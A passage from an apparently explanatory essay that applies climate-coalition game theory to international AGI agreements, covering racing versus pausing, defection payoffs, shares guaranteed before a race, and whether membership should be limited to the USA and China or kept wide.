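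Frequent renegotiation can also discourage investment. Harstad (2009) found that short climate agreements can be worse than none because of hold-up. Countries invest less in new technology because paying for it before the next talks would weaken their bargaining position. A government asked to build data centres or chip factories for a joint project would have the same worry. Harstad also found that renegotiation, properly used, can restore the best outcome.

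Repeated interaction can also restrain rivals without payments. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that choose how fast to advance and can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. Both companies race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, and in between either can happen. Each company holds back partly because it fears that its rival will start racing.

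They derive a simple condition for when two equal companies are both better off keeping pace with safety than racing for ever. The effective disaster rate must be at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI progress, and α − β is the rate at which both companies' profits grow when they race side by side. If g is one half and profits grow by 4 percent a year, the threshold is 2 percent a year. Meeting the threshold does not guarantee restraint, because one company might still gain by pulling ahead. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because rivals then respond too late. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to competition between the USA and China.

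Penalties for leaving would also work well for an AGI project where outsiders gain. In the first column of the table, a penalty of one third on each leaver would be enough to remove the deficit. Members can also refuse to trade in AI itself, which is a more direct penalty than a tariff on unrelated goods. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others for an international body that would certify states' compliance with safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

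*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit to their markets only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. It argues that limits on chip exports work only temporarily, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that dangerous systems need and people can already download capable models. Access to a large market remains useful for bargaining for longer. However, exclusion would do much less harm to a state that leads in AI than to one that depends on others' AI. Tariffs had a similar weakness in Bourany's climate clubs, where they did little harm to some of the countries most tempted to leave.

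Where outsiders lose, the project is stable without a penalty for leaving, and adding one only weakens the members' bargaining position. A penalty of 1 would let B and C keep A in the project by giving it 2 instead of 3. A project that combined public safety work with a private lead in capabilities would therefore do better to penalise breaches of safety rules than to penalise leaving.

### Unknown payoffs

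All of this assumes the members know their exit payoffs. In the first column, if C's true exit payoff were 3 instead of 4, the deficit would disappear and all three states could stay. Climate modellers have worked on such estimates for decades, but the five models that Lessmann and colleagues compared still gave conflicting results on whether the USA would leave a coalition of rich countries.

People disagree about how valuable it would be to win a race to AGI. The blogger act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, argues that climate cooperation becomes easier as damage becomes visible and governments meet repeatedly. A race to AGI might have only one round, with progress hidden from rivals and a lead that keeps growing. A state that broke an agreement could then gain an advantage that no later agreement would reverse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing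 to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They add that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. act65 accepts a version of this last point, saying that breaking an agreement may be worth very little if racing makes a state likely to lose control of what it builds.

### When only two states matter

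A climate coalition can lose one of its many members and continue. In the AI race, many researchers count only two decisive players, the USA and China, so if either left a joint project, no coalition would remain for it to free-ride on. The surplus is then the gain from cooperating, and the main question studied with climate models, how many members will stay, hardly arises. However, a state can still cheat and gain a head start.

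Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. They model only two because computing power and talent are concentrated. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and W = 1 means the winner takes everything. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of one.

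A simplified calculation with two equally capable states shows how these numbers interact:

1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely and expects 1 − W/2.
2. Suppose a state that races alone is sure to get there first. It expects 0.85 − 0.15C.
3. Pausing is better if the other state pauses too and C is at least (W/2 − 0.15)/0.15.
4. For a winner-takes-all race, C must be at least 2.3. With W at 0.7 it need only be 1.3.

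But if the other state races, a state that pauses is certain to lose and does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Each state therefore wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". In their full model, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and differences in capability produce three other situations: both states pause whatever the other does, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. A pause by both states is stable without any payment in "Trust" and in the situation where both pause whatever the other does.

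Whether an agreement lasts also depends on how much the first state to break it can gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much a sudden exit would raise the leaver's chance of winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each get half the value of AGI under an agreement, with a 2 percent risk of losing everything. Staying is then worth 0.49 to each state. If leaving restarts the race with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a state with a 60 percent chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided would get 0.48 by leaving, so it stays, but at 65 percent it would get 0.52, so it leaves.

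By this test, a joint laboratory might do worse than separate national programmes that states can inspect. If one state seized the shared laboratory, the others could be left with nothing to restart, whereas states that kept their own programmes could resume quickly. The paper argues that agreements based on verification may give the first defector less of an advantage than critics expect. Forethought's plan to spread data centres and shutdown switches across several countries responds to the same danger.

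### A winner with no reason to pay

States could insure each other against losing the race, but only before they know who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the USA and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything.

The surplus test can show how this opportunity shrinks. Suppose the winner of a two-state race takes everything, and the value of resources to each state grows with their square root, so the first few percent matter most. A state with a 20 percent chance of winning would accept a guaranteed share as small as 4 percent, the square of its chance. The last column shows what remains after each state receives the smallest share it would accept.

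| Leader's chance of winning | Share the leader would accept | Share the other would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The gain from an agreement is largest when the states are evenly matched and disappears when the winner is certain. An agreement made early still has to hold once the winner is known. If A in the three-state example earned all the revenue and had promised B and C equal shares of the surplus, it could save 8.8 by breaking its promise. A donor in climate policy can pay into a fund in advance, but A can't pay in revenue from a system it hasn't built yet.

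*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes ensuring that states honour such promises as a central challenge. It says states would need very robust technical and institutional safeguards, and would have to cooperate on the technical ones even if they did no AI research together. Forethought proposes one such safeguard in a separate piece, which argues that middle powers, the states too weak to win the race themselves, should demand that the USA design any superintelligence to refuse to crush them. That could bind a future American government better than a treaty, but other states would have to check how the system was trained, and the USA could later build another without the restriction.

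### Small or wide membership

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a governing council that starts with only the USA and China, because no agreement can work without them and a small number of parties can respond faster. Forethought also expects a few founders to reach agreement more quickly, based on Intelsat's history. More members would also make secrets harder to protect.

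Limiting membership to the great powers would still leave the hardest disagreement, which is between the USA and China. Chatham House judges enforceable agreements between them politically impossible at present, and says their rivalry has stalled talks on global AI governance. The USA sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model weights.

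The main argument for wide membership is that the risks of AI, such as help with biological weapons, cross borders. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises plans for a closed group of friendly states for this reason. Anton Leicht, interviewed by Reed (2026), argues that most countries other than the USA and China are on course to bear all the risk of AI and receive almost none of the benefit. Governments in that position have little reason to enforce rules they had no part in writing. A wider group would also control more of the world's markets, so exclusion from them would be a stronger penalty.

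These arguments are easier to reconcile if the safety rules and the laboratory have separate memberships. States benefit from others' restraint even if they don't join, so payments or trade penalties may be needed to bring in enough of them. A laboratory with a valuable lead attracts members without these incentives, but leaks and slow decisions would do it more harm. Many states could follow the safety rules and share the benefits while a few ran the laboratory, which is close to what Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

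A larger project wouldn't necessarily be safer. In the climate models, a larger coalition usually cuts emissions further, but in an AGI project, more members bring more money and chips, which could speed up development. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. In return, it hopes the project would gain a big enough lead to pause for months at a dangerous point. It also recognises that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict, in which case the members might feel unable to pause.

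The surplus test does not count the risk to everyone else. In the case where outsiders lose, adding C to the pair of A and B raises the three states' total from 10.5 to 15. If the faster project also imposed an expected loss of 6 on the rest of the world, the world as a whole would be 1.5 worse off, but all three members would still want to stay.
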